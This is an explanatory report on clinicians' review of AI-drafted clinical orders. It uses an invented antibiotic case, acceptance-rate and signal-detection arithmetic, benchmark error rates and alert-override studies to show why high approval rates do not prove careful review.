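# Human Review of AI-Drafted Clinical Orders: Measuring Acceptance, Changes, Rejection and Missed Errors

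## AI-drafted clinical orders and the clinician's review

A clinical order is an instruction to do something for a patient, such as supply a drug, run a blood test, take a scan or arrange a referral. Clinicians enter most orders in an electronic health record, the software that holds the patient's chart, and an order takes effect when an authorized person signs it. Since 2025, several companies have offered AI systems that draft orders. An AI-drafted order is one that such a system prepares and that takes effect only when a clinician signs it.

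The clinician's signature on an AI-drafted order is meant to be the safeguard, since AI systems make mistakes and someone has to notice them. But the signature looks the same in the record whether the clinician spent two minutes reading the chart or clicked the button within half a second, so the hard question about drafted orders is how to tell these cases apart.

### The path of one order

In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman sees her family doctor about burning when she urinates. An app on the doctor's phone records the visit. "I'll put you on Bactrim for that," the doctor says. Bactrim is a common antibiotic that combines sulfamethoxazole and trimethoprim. When the visit ends, a prescription is waiting in her record for one double-strength tablet twice a day for ten days, addressed to her usual pharmacy.

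While the two are still talking, either of them can stop the order by speaking up. The software also filters orders, but it isn't accountable for what it leaves out. Microsoft's *Manage orders*, a guide to its Dragon Copilot assistant, tells clinicians to say clearly that they intend to place an order, because the system applies strict criteria to what it picks up. If the system misses an instruction, no one has a draft to review.

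The draft then stays unsigned. Epic, the largest US supplier of health record systems to hospitals, calls this "pending" an order. According to WesternU's *Getting Started with Epic*, support staff can pend a prescription, but only a user with prescribing privileges can sign it. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic unveils AI solutions for clinicians, patients and RCM* reports that drafts from a visit collect in what Epic executives call a "shopping cart", which the doctor goes through at the end. Until then, a nurse who opens the order can query it and the doctor can delete it.

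The prescriber decides when signing the order. The record's automatic checks run at about the same time, so a prescription that conflicts with a listed allergy or another drug may trigger an alert that the prescriber must heed or dismiss.

The pharmacist reviews the prescription next and can hold it and call the doctor. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes the usual process, in which technicians transcribe the prescription into a standard format and a pharmacist checks the result for accuracy and for interactions with the patient's other drugs. Errors the pharmacist catches count as near misses. China requires this review for every prescription before dispensing, but *Performance of large language models in prescription review* puts the daily load at hundreds to thousands of prescriptions, which leaves little time for each. Pharmacists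 do not review orders for blood tests or scans. A laboratory or radiology department may question a request, but the clinician's signature is often the last careful check on a routine blood test.

In the last step, someone hands over the tablets or, in hospital, a nurse gives them. The nurse can refuse to give them, and the patient can still mention that a similar drug once gave her a rash.

Pharmacists have also begun to use AI when they verify orders. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) reports that Advocate Health, a US hospital group, uses an AI agent to condense a patient's history, medications and progress notes for this check. The summary may well help the pharmacists, but it also makes the second check less independent of the first, because a fact missing from the chart will be missing from both the draft and the summary.

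### Where the drafts come from

Most of the new products draft orders from the conversation during the visit. Abridge, a company that began with AI-written visit notes, launched drafted prescriptions for outpatient clinics in June 2025. The market is large, since nearly three-quarters of US outpatient visits lead to at least one prescription, according to a federal figure cited by Abridge (2025). The company has since added laboratory tests, imaging, referrals, procedures and immunizations, according to its *Product Pulse*. In Fierce Healthcare's *Abridge launches gen AI tool for inpatient clinicians, adds outpatient orders feature*, Abridge's chief executive, Shiv Rao, described the orders as ready for the doctor to "trust and verify".

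Health record vendors followed. On February 2, 2026, Oracle (2026) announced that its Clinical AI Agent could draft laboratory tests, imaging, new and refilled prescriptions and follow-up appointments from the conversation, for physicians to review and approve. That same month, Epic released AI Charting, which drafts the visit note and queues up orders. By August the tool, renamed Chart with Art, was live in more than 70 specialties, according to Epic in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). None of these announcements reports how many orders were drafted or how many were wrong. A release also doesn't mean that every hospital with access is using the feature. In April 2026, according to Oracle, Southwest General was already using its note-writing tool but was still only planning to adopt order creation.

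The products differ in how much of the order the software writes. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot writes the least. In its basic form, it lists what the doctor said as numbered suggestions, which Microsoft calls "memory aids", and the doctor looks up the real order and places it. Where a hospital has connected it to the health record, the record matches each suggestion to items in its catalogue and shows a list to choose from. Oracle's tool completes the order, drawing on the patient's past orders, the physician's favourites and the organization's preferences. *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (Pennic, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who says only "Amoxicillin", after which the system infers the likely dose, frequency and pharmacy. These details are guesses based on habit and are usually good, but they appear in the same typeface as the drug the doctor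 chose.

Identifying the orders in a consultation is itself difficult. The *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (2025) describes a research competition in which systems had to turn a consultation into a list of orders, each with a description, a type, a reason and the line of the transcript it came from. Conversations contain interruptions and changes of mind, and they mention drugs the patient already takes, which the system must leave off the list unless the doctor renews them. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) found that extraction improved when a system could ask the clinician about details that were missing from the transcript or only implied. However, the simulated clinician in that test had the correct list of orders to answer from, so the gain would probably be smaller with a busy doctor.

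The other main source of drafts is the renewal request, in which a patient or pharmacy asks for more of a drug without a visit. *Leveraging and Improving Refill Protocols at Your Health System*, an account from Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, reports that primary care physicians receive 10 to 25 of these requests a day and spend about half an hour on them, or one to three minutes each.

Much of this work was automatic before generative AI. Penn's software checks each request against a protocol, a list of yes-or-no conditions such as a recent visit, an up-to-date blood test and a result within range. A request fails if any answer is "no". Of all requests, 58% pass, 24% fail and 18% concern drugs that have no protocol. When a request passes, Penn treats the provider's verification as complete. A nurse may approve the request, and a provider cosigns. Requests that fail on an abnormal result go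 straight to the provider. The protocols deliberately leave out drug interactions, which other software handles, so a pass covers less than the cosigning provider may think.

Newer products put a conversational AI in front of this process. Hello Patient's agent takes the refill call, collects the details and routes the request to the person who approves it, as Demirsar (2026), in *How an AI agent handles prescription refill requests, and where it stops*, describes. mdhub's *Medication Refill Line* goes a step further and drafts the refill to the clinic's protocol. The company promises that a clinician always approves, yet the same page has the AI handing the draft to a medical assistant "to review and approve". Who has actually reviewed such a refill is unclear before anyone opens a log. (In Utah, a pilot announced in January 2026 lets an AI agent renew some prescriptions autonomously, as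 *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes.)

A doctor reviewing an order drafted from a visit can compare it with a decision made minutes earlier. For a renewal, the doctor may not have thought about the patient in months and has to reconstruct the reasoning from the information on screen, which can be sparse. A policy memorandum from the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) contrasts the full chart with dispensing data, which show what a pharmacy supplied and when. Dispensing data omit a reaction noted after a single dose, a clinician's worry that the patient is not taking the drug or is passing it on, and a discharge summary that stopped the drug, so a prescription can look active after a hospital has ended it.

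### What the reviewer has to check

The antibiotic from the first visit gives an idea of the work. Suppose these are the facts:

| | In the draft | In the chart, or known to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Indication | Urinary tract infection | Two days of symptoms, no urine test |
| Allergy | Nothing | Allergy list blank; she remembers a rash after a "sulfa" antibiotic |
| Dose | One double-strength tablet twice a day, 10 days | The doctor's usual prescription |
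| Kidney function | Nothing | Creatinine clearance 24 mL/min |
| Other drugs | Nothing | Warfarin, a blood thinner |
| Monitoring | Nothing | No clotting test due for three weeks |

The indication is easier to review than the rest of the order. The *Bactrim* label restricts the drug to infections proven or strongly suspected to be bacterial, and the symptoms may be enough to meet that standard. A doctor might still want a urine culture, which the draft does not include.

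Allergy is worse, because a blank list is weak evidence that the patient has no allergies. Sulfonamides, the drug family in question, can in rare cases cause fatal reactions, according to the warning in NDCList's *FDA Label for Sulfamethoxazole And Trimethoprim*. Yet *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) describes a district hospital where 114 of 117 drug-allergy boxes were only partly complete and the other three were empty. Records can also list allergies that patients don't have. In another study covered in the same paper, 20 of 55 patients who returned to a medical center after a negative penicillin skin test had the allergy back in their records without good reason. The reviewer therefore has to ask the patient about allergies, though nothing in the draft prompts them to do so.

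The dose, though right for most adults, is wrong for this patient. The labelled dose is half the usual regimen when creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood, is between 15 and 30 mL/min, as PrescriberPoint's *Sulfamethoxazole and Trimethoprim* shows. A system that completes orders from the doctor's favourites would tend to produce this error. Oracle's announcement does not list laboratory results among the software's inputs. The software may still use them, but a reviewer could not safely assume that it had done so.

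The patient also takes warfarin. The antibiotic can prolong clotting time in people on warfarin, and NDCList's copy of the label calls for monitoring the INR, a standard measure of clotting. Even with the right dose, then, the draft would also need an order for a blood test within days. Together, the patient's kidney function, the warfarin and the remembered rash would probably lead a careful doctor to choose another drug.

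None of this is visible as a mistake. The draft is complete, well formed and true to what the doctor said.

### Names for what can go wrong

A clinician accepts a draft by signing it unchanged, modifies it by changing it before signing, and rejects it by discarding it. Modifications range in importance from halving the Bactrim dose, which protects the patient, to rewording "twice a day" as "every 12 hours", which doesn't affect safety. A doctor who ignores a draft and writes a different order from scratch has also rejected it, but may leave no explicit record of doing so.

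Rubber-stamping means approving drafts regardless of whether they are right. A hundred approvals of correct drafts are not evidence for or against it, because they don't show what the clinician would have done with a wrong draft.

One cause of rubber-stamping is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of finding and weighing the information oneself. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a related problem, automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when their shift is ending. Reviewing a batch of drafted orders at the end of a clinic fits that description fairly well. Clinicians who place no special trust in the system can show the same pattern of approvals because they are rushed or believe the pharmacist will catch any important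 errors.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of clinical software that issues warnings, participants made commission errors when they acted on incorrect alerts and omission errors when they missed prescribing mistakes that the software had not flagged. With AI drafts, signing the full dose of Bactrim is a commission error, and failing to order the clotting test because the draft left it out is an omission error. The omission is harder to find afterwards because everything in the approved order may have been correct.

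Alert fatigue is older and better known. Légat and colleagues quote a definition of it as a physician becoming less responsive to a type of alert after seeing it repeatedly. An override means going ahead with an order despite the alert.

### Alerts and drafts

Tired approval of AI-drafted orders may be psychologically similar to alert fatigue, but it appears in the record as agreement rather than as an override. An alert interrupts an order that a clinician has written, and a clinician who has stopped paying attention dismisses the alert. When the AI writes the order, the clinician is supposed to object if something is wrong, so one who has stopped paying attention approves the draft.

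Overriding an alert or approving a draft is not by itself a sign of poor review. Doctors often override an allergy alert because the patient has taken the drug before without trouble, and they approve most sound drafts on their merits. But the two tasks differ in which choice takes more effort. In the renewal workflow that WesternU documents, one click on "Approve As Requested" signs the order, closes the encounter and marks the message done, while refusing opens another screen for entering a reason. Users can also build a shortcut button for routine approvals, and a checkbox controls whether they can edit the response before it is sent.

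An allergy alert that fires when a clinician signs an AI-drafted order can catch an error in the draft, provided the allergy list is accurate and the clinician reads the alert. A clinician who pays attention to neither the draft nor the alert can let a wrong order through in two clicks, by approving the order and then dismissing the alert.

Every time a clinician overrides an alert, the override records a disagreement with the software, often with a stated reason, so a hospital auditing its alerts has a list of contested cases to examine. An approved AI draft leaves no such record, so someone has to check the approved drafts independently to find the wrong ones.

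## What acceptance, modification and rejection rates can reveal

Suppose a hospital reports that its doctors sign 93% of AI-drafted orders unchanged. The drafts may be very good, or the doctors may have stopped reading them. To find out which, evaluators would have to classify each draft by whether it was correct as well as by what the reviewer did with it.

| | Reviewer accepts the draft | Reviewer changes or rejects it |
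|---|---|---|
| Draft is wrong | p(1 − d) | pd |
| Draft is sound | (1 − p)(1 − f) | (1 − p)f |

The draft error rate, p, is the share of drafts that are clinically wrong before review. The catch rate, d, is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects or rejects. The needless-change rate, f, is the share of sound drafts that the reviewer changes or rejects. Adding up the "accepts" column gives the figure that the hospital reported:

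acceptance rate = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)

Patients are exposed to only one part of that sum, the wrong drafts that the reviewer signs anyway:

residual error rate = p(1 − d)

The health record supplies the acceptance rate but not p, d or f, and one equation can't fix three unknowns.

### Two reviewers who both accept 93%

Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 drafts, 50 of which are wrong. Reviewer A corrects 40 of the wrong drafts and needlessly changes 30 sound ones. Reviewer B changes 70 drafts at random, so on average 3.5 of those are wrong and 66.5 are sound. Both reviewers accept 930 drafts, or 93%, but A misses 10 errors while B misses 46.5 on average.

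Reviewer B changes 7% of drafts despite rubber-stamping, so a healthy-looking modification rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is checking the drafts. Splitting the changed drafts into modifications and rejections doesn't help much. It adds a second equation but also more unknowns, because modifications and rejections each need separate rates for wrong drafts and sound ones.

A hospital could learn more by having an expert examine the 70 changed drafts. The expert would find that more than half of A's changes fixed an error, compared with one in twenty of B's. That is good evidence that A is reading the orders, but it doesn't give A's catch rate. The 40 errors A corrected could be out of 50 or out of 400, because the errors A missed are among the drafts that nobody has examined.

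If the hospital knows p, the share of drafts that were wrong, from another source, the acceptance rate sets a minimum for the residual error rate. A reviewer who changes 7% of drafts cannot have corrected more than 7%. So if 20% of drafts were wrong, at least 13% of all drafts were both wrong and signed. If only 5% were wrong, the residual error rate could be anything from 0 to 5%.

Trends are no easier to interpret. Suppose A's acceptance rate rises from 93% to 95.3% after a software update. The company's dashboard would look the same whether the drafts had improved or A's review had become less effective. If the draft error rate fell from 5% to 2% and A reviewed as carefully as before, 4 errors per 1,000 drafts now get through. If the drafts are no better and A's catch rate fell from 80% to 34%, about 33 get through.

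The acceptance rate also depends on the denominator. If the software produces 1,000 drafts and doctors open 800, sign 744 unchanged, edit 26 and discard 30, the acceptance rate is 74% of drafts produced, 93% of drafts seen and 97% of drafts used. An edit can also leave the error in place. A doctor who shortens the Bactrim course from ten days to seven but leaves the full dose has modified a wrong draft without catching the dosing error. The formulas above would count this as a success because they treat every change to a wrong draft as a fix.

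### Skill and leniency

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates a reviewer's skill at spotting wrong drafts from the reviewer's readiness to object. It assumes that reviewers feel some suspicion about every draft, feel more on average about wrong ones, and object when their suspicion passes a threshold. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

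Skill, called sensitivity, is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong drafts arouse and the average that sound drafts arouse, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(d) − z(f)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. The symbol d′ (read "d prime") is calculated partly from the catch rate d, but is a different measure. Reviewer A has a catch rate of 80% and a needless-change rate of 3.2%, so d′ is 0.84 − (−1.86), or about 2.7. Reviewer B changes 7% of wrong drafts and 7% of sound ones, so d′ is 0.

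The position of the threshold is the response bias. A reviewer can become more lenient or stricter without becoming any better or worse at telling wrong drafts from sound ones. Here is Reviewer A at three thresholds, with d′ held at 2.7 and 50 wrong drafts in 1,000:

| Threshold | Wrong drafts caught (of 50) | Sound drafts changed (of 950) | Acceptance rate | Wrong orders signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
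| Lenient | 27.5 | 5 | 96.8% | 22.5 |
| As in the example | 40 | 30 | 93% | 10 |
| Strict | 47.5 | 138 | 81.4% | 2.5 |

If a single reviewer's skill and drafts stay constant, a higher acceptance rate means that more errors get through. But both usually change, and reviewers differ in skill as well as leniency. At the strict setting, the reviewer catches 7.5 more errors than at the middle one but also makes 108 more needless changes, each of which takes time and could introduce a mistake.

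Skill in this sense depends on both the reviewer and the screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poorly designed interfaces, badly placed cues and too little viewing time among the factors that impair detection, along with lapses in attention, motivation and training. The doctor reviewing the Bactrim order might know that poor kidney function calls for a lower dose, but still not suspect an error if the creatinine clearance is two screens away.

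The model simplifies by assuming that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for wrong and sound drafts. It also treats all errors as equal and gives no finite d′ for a reviewer who catches every error. In practice, the bigger obstacle is that someone has to establish which drafts were wrong before d and f, and therefore d′, can be calculated. Researchers can do this in experiments that plant errors in AI advice, because they know the answers in advance.

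### What the clinician would have done alone

When a doctor signs a wrong draft, the draft may have misled the doctor, or the doctor may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. The catch rate is the same in both cases. Similarly, a doctor who agrees with a sound draft may have judged it to be right or may already have had the same order in mind.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by recording the person's own decision first. The participant decides, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. The researchers set aside cases in which the first decision and the advice agree, since these don't show whom the participant relied on. The remaining cases give two measures:

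- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose a doctor reviews 50 wrong drafts after first writing each order unaided. The doctor's own order was right in 40 cases, and the doctor keeps it in 30 of them and switches to the draft in 10. In the remaining 10 cases, the doctor had made the same mistake as the AI and signs the draft. The catch rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%, while relative self-reliance, the share of correct initial orders the doctor keeps, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Of the 20 errors that got through, the 10 where the doctor switched from a correct order can be attributed to the draft.

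In this non-medical experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong half the time. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict kept a correct answer against wrong advice in 72% of cases, but switched from a wrong answer to correct advice in only 30%. Highlighting the words behind the AI's verdict raised the rate of switching to correct advice to 39%, a statistically borderline increase, and had no significant effect on how often people kept correct answers. Participants mostly erred by ignoring the AI's good advice rather than rubber-stamping its verdicts. Final accuracy alone, which was 54% without the highlighting and 56% with it, would not have shown this pattern.

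Keeping the two measures separate is useful because a combined score can improve while people catch no more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), another non-clinical experiment, adding written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

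This method is hard to apply to drafted orders. Asking doctors to write every order before they see the draft would defeat the purpose of the assistant, although a hospital could do it for a small sample. For orders drafted from a visit, the recording already contains part of the doctor's first decision. The doctor said "Bactrim" before the software wrote anything, but did not say how many milligrams, so there is no earlier decision to compare with the drafted dose. Renewals usually have no earlier decision to compare with any part of the order.

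The AI may also repeat a mistake in the doctor's earlier input. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 models and found that they could repeat harmful next steps that a clinician had suggested. Keeping only the steps that a model recommended consistently over repeated runs substantially reduced this repetition. When the AI still repeats a mistake, the doctor will probably read the draft as confirmation. Schemmer and colleagues' two measures would leave out such a case because the doctor's first decision and the AI's advice agree.

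### How much an edit changes

Some evaluations of AI drafts measure the size of the reviewer's edits instead of counting them. A common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the signed version. Software can compute it for every draft, and for long texts such as visit notes it gives a rough idea of how much work the clinician did.

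Edit distance can be badly misleading for orders. Changing "warfarin 2 mg" to "warfarin 5 mg" takes one edit and multiplies the dose by two and a half. The harmless change from "twice a day" to "every 12 hours" takes 12 edits, and a doctor who rewrites a whole sentence of instructions to the patient can produce a distance of 50 without affecting the treatment. The distance between the names of two very different drugs can also be small. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* gives the example of a transcript in which "losartan", a blood pressure drug, becomes "lorazepam", a sedative, which is a change of five edits.

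Counting shared words has the same flaw. The MEDIQA-OE competition scores an order's description by how many words it shares with the reference answer. One of its examples is "lasix 40 milligrams a day". An answer that doubled the dose to 80 would share four of the five words and score 0.80. "Furosemide 40 mg daily" is correct, because Lasix is a brand of furosemide, but it shares only the number and would score about 0.22.

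Alternatively, clinicians can grade the consequence of each change. In *First, do NOHARM*, a benchmark of AI advice on medical consultations, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) weighted mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24. They chose the ratio because it kept the ranking of models stable, so it doesn't measure how much worse a severe harm is. The scoring also gives half credit for the right drug at a different dose, which would be lenient on the Bactrim draft. Still, such weights count the warfarin edit as more serious than the rewritten sentence.

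### How often the drafts are wrong

The 5% draft error rate in the example was an assumption. Without error figures from the vendors, the nearest evidence comes from benchmarks.

The most direct test is the MEDIQA-OE competition. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* reports results on 100 test consultations containing 255 orders. The winning team, using GPT-4, had an F1 score of 81.8 out of 100 for finding the right set of orders. F1 combines precision (the share of the system's orders that were in the right set) with recall (the share of the right set that the system found). The team scored 66.8 for the wording of the orders, including the drug and dose, and 29.5 for the reason behind each order.

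The newest result on this test, published in October 2026, is no higher. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.1 for finding the orders, using the competition's own basic prompt. When the researchers supplied the correct list of orders, the score rose only to 76.4, and they attribute the remaining gap to noise in the model's output and the scoring. The human annotators did not fully agree with one another either (their agreement score was 0.768). The score of 70.1 therefore does not mean that 30% of the model's orders were mistaken. The true error rate of a current system could be much lower, because stronger models have come out since and a commercial product would use a more careful prompt.

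Replacing explicit details with vague references such as "same as last time" lowered the model's score from 70.1 to 54.0, while simulated mishearings lowered it only to 67.4. In a separate audit of notes drafted from 3,000 real primary care visits, an AI auditor attributed a third of the missing facts to information that existed only in the chart, and under 1% to garbled speech. The audit covered notes, but orders drafted from the same recordings would lack the same facts. A doctor who checks an order only against memory of the conversation will tend to miss those gaps.

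Accuracy also depends heavily on what counts as correct. *Clinical Intent Extraction* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) tested five models on passages that described planned clinical actions. The models identified the type of action, such as a medication or a laboratory test, in 85% to 91% of cases, but got all four labelled fields right in only 18% to 35%. The fields were the type, the action itself, how binding the request was and how strongly the clinician had put it. A model can evidently recognize that a sentence is about a drug but fail to identify whether the doctor ordered it or was only considering it.

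Extracting an order faithfully doesn't make it a good order, as the Bactrim case showed. Wu and colleagues tested the clinical judgment behind AI advice, using 100 cases based on real questions from primary care doctors to specialists, plus 1,000 variants. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, including tests, drugs and referrals. Advice from 20 language models and four AI tools built for clinicians could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37%. Wu and colleagues warn that these are not real-world event rates. The cases were hard enough that a doctor had asked a specialist, and the automatic grader often marked an action as missing if the advice only implied it.

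More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. *CAREAgent* (2026), a study of a system that generates orders, found a similar pattern for medications, with relatively high precision but low recall. Acceptance rates don't capture omissions, because an order that the AI failed to draft, such as the clotting test in the Bactrim case, does not appear in the table at the start. To count omissions, an auditor has to start from the patient's needs, not the list of drafts.

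### When errors become rare

In the formula for the residual error rate, p and d may not be independent. Research on visual search has found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. A reviewer may therefore miss a larger share of errors when a better assistant makes fewer of them.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer.

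Training does not remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine breast screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work. This is strong evidence because the images were identical and the readers were experts doing their own job.

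Part of the explanation is response bias. Observers who rarely see a target get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one group of researchers tried seven remedies and only one helped, which was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if people had lowered their threshold for objecting. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the low-prevalence effect as stubborn.

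Doctors probably also catch a smaller share of the errors in drafted orders as errors become rarer, because they can get into the habit of clicking "approve" much as people searching images get into the habit of answering "nothing there". The tasks do differ, since a doctor reviewing an order compares a few lines of text with a chart and can't spot many errors without looking something up.

Suppose an upgrade cuts the draft error rate from 5% to 1%, and Reviewer A's catch rate falls from 80% to 40% because errors are now so rare. The number of errors signed per 1,000 drafts drops from 10 to 6. Patients are better off, but by much less than the fivefold drop in draft errors suggests. If A stopped catching errors altogether, 10 would get through, as many as before the upgrade. A lower catch rate therefore makes the signature a weaker safeguard, but it does not necessarily put patients in more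 danger.

### Auditing the accepted drafts

A hospital can estimate the residual error rate without knowing p, d or f by checking a random sample of accepted drafts against the chart. In the example, about 1.1% of the orders Reviewer A accepted are wrong, compared with 5% of Reviewer B's. Multiplying these figures by the 93% acceptance rate gives the wrong orders each reviewer accepted as a share of all drafts.

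Such an audit may well find no errors, but some accepted drafts outside the sample could still be wrong. If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding no errors in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives an upper 95% limit of approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three. Finding no errors in 60 accepted drafts gives an upper limit of 5%, only just low enough to rule out a reviewer like B. Finding none in 300 lowers the limit to 1%, but a clinic that signs 50,000 drafts a year could still be signing nearly 500 wrong orders.

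The same arithmetic applies to the catch rate. A reviewer who catches all 30 wrong drafts in a test could still miss up to 10% of wrong drafts over the long run, so the number of seeded errors (known mistakes placed among real drafts) matters in any test of review.

The rule applies only to independent cases. Three hundred accepted drafts from one doctor's renewals of one blood pressure drug are closer to a single case repeated than to 300 separate ones, and they provide little evidence about antibiotic orders. The rule also assumes that the auditor would recognize an error, but an auditor who sees the same blank allergy list as the prescriber will pass the same Bactrim order.

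## Evidence from drug-safety alerts in order entry

Hospitals have logged clinicians' responses to drug-safety alerts since the early 2000s. These alerts warn of allergies, drug interactions, unusual doses and similar hazards. In several studies, pharmacists and doctors also reviewed charts to judge whether clinicians had been right to override the alerts. AI-drafted orders don't yet have such a long record, so the alert logs are the best available guide to what clinicians do when software prompts them about orders all day.

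### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians override most of the alerts they see. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, whose average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, counted 4,446,730 alerts at two Riyadh hospitals over two and a half years. Physicians overrode 95.2% of them. Almost 80% of the alerts warned of a duplicate drug. Some of these arose because the software can treat different tablet strengths of the same drug as duplicates, so a doctor who has to combine several strengths to order 9 mg of warfarin can set off several warnings. For inpatients, the system produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered.

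*Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues) examined 611,192 alerts at two Boston hospitals and found that the override rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. A change in the mix of alerts may explain part of the rise. Opioids set off 48% of these alerts, up from about a third at one of the hospitals in the late 1990s, and doctors overrode opioid alerts more often than those for any other common group of drugs.

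The Boston doctors overrode some alerts much less often than others, however. They overrode 98% of the alerts about one preparation of hydromorphone for patients with a listed allergy to Percocet, a related opioid painkiller. For patients with a listed sulfa allergy, they overrode only about 40% of the alerts about double-strength trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the Bactrim tablet in the invented example. If the woman's rash had been on her allergy list, a Boston doctor would have cancelled the order about three times in five. Doctors also overrode fewer alerts when the drug exactly matched the listed allergen (74.6%) than when it only belonged to the same group (89.1%). But they still overrode 74.1% of the exact-match alerts when the listed reaction was potentially life-threatening.

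### Judging an override case by case

If most alerts were irrelevant, a careful doctor would have a high override rate. To find out whether most alerts are irrelevant, reviewers have to examine individual cases and decide what makes an alert "right".

In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), pharmacists at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany reviewed 647 alerts from software the hospital had already tailored to its own needs. They first checked whether an alert's content agreed with drug labels and reference databases, and then whether it mattered for the patient. For example, one alert correctly warned that candesartan and spironolactone together can raise potassium, but the pharmacists rated it irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. Of the 647 alerts, 82.7% had correct content, but only 105 (16%) were both correct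 and relevant.

The same pharmacists raised 244 concerns with doctors on ward rounds, including many that the software had not flagged, and the doctors accepted 92% of them. Doctors evidently act on warnings that someone has checked for relevance, although they also find it harder to dismiss a pharmacist in person than a pop-up.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, went a step further and judged the doctors' responses as well as the alerts. They studied the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, where alerts appear as text beside the order and don't require a response. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 cases from 20 kinds of alert that doctors often override:

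| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode the alert | Reviewers could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert | 8 | 340 | 6 |

Only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) were relevant, and the reviewers considered 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. However, the doctors overrode 15 of the 28 alerts that they should have followed. Their overall override rate doesn't show these errors. It was 92.9%, almost the same as the 92.7% for a doctor who followed all 28 relevant alerts and overrode the other 354. Because so few alerts were relevant, the true share of relevant alerts that doctors follow could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 64%.

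The reviewers' verdicts are also uncertain. The reviewers often disagreed before discussing a case, with a kappa of 0.28 for the doctors' responses (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The system didn't ask doctors for their reasons, so the reviewers had to infer them from the chart. The studies in Poly and colleagues' review reported much higher agreement, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97. In those studies, teams of clinicians wrote criteria for each type of alert and checked the doctor's stated reason against guidelines and the chart. "Will monitor", for example, could justify an override. But as Poly and colleagues point out, a stated reason doesn't show that the doctor knew of the potential harm or did any monitoring.

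Many stated reasons for overrides contain no information. In Riyadh, physicians chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. They typed their own explanation for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across the studies in Poly and colleagues' review. For alerts about kidney function, it was 12% in a study of outpatients and 87.5% in one from intensive care. In Riyadh, pharmacists approved 79.5% of the 307 overrides they sampled. That figure doesn't describe all 4.2 million overrides in the log, because the pharmacists drew similar numbers from most types of alert. Duplicate-drug warnings made up 80% of the log but only 12% of the sample. Pharmacists approved overrides of new allergy alerts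 least often, at 43%.

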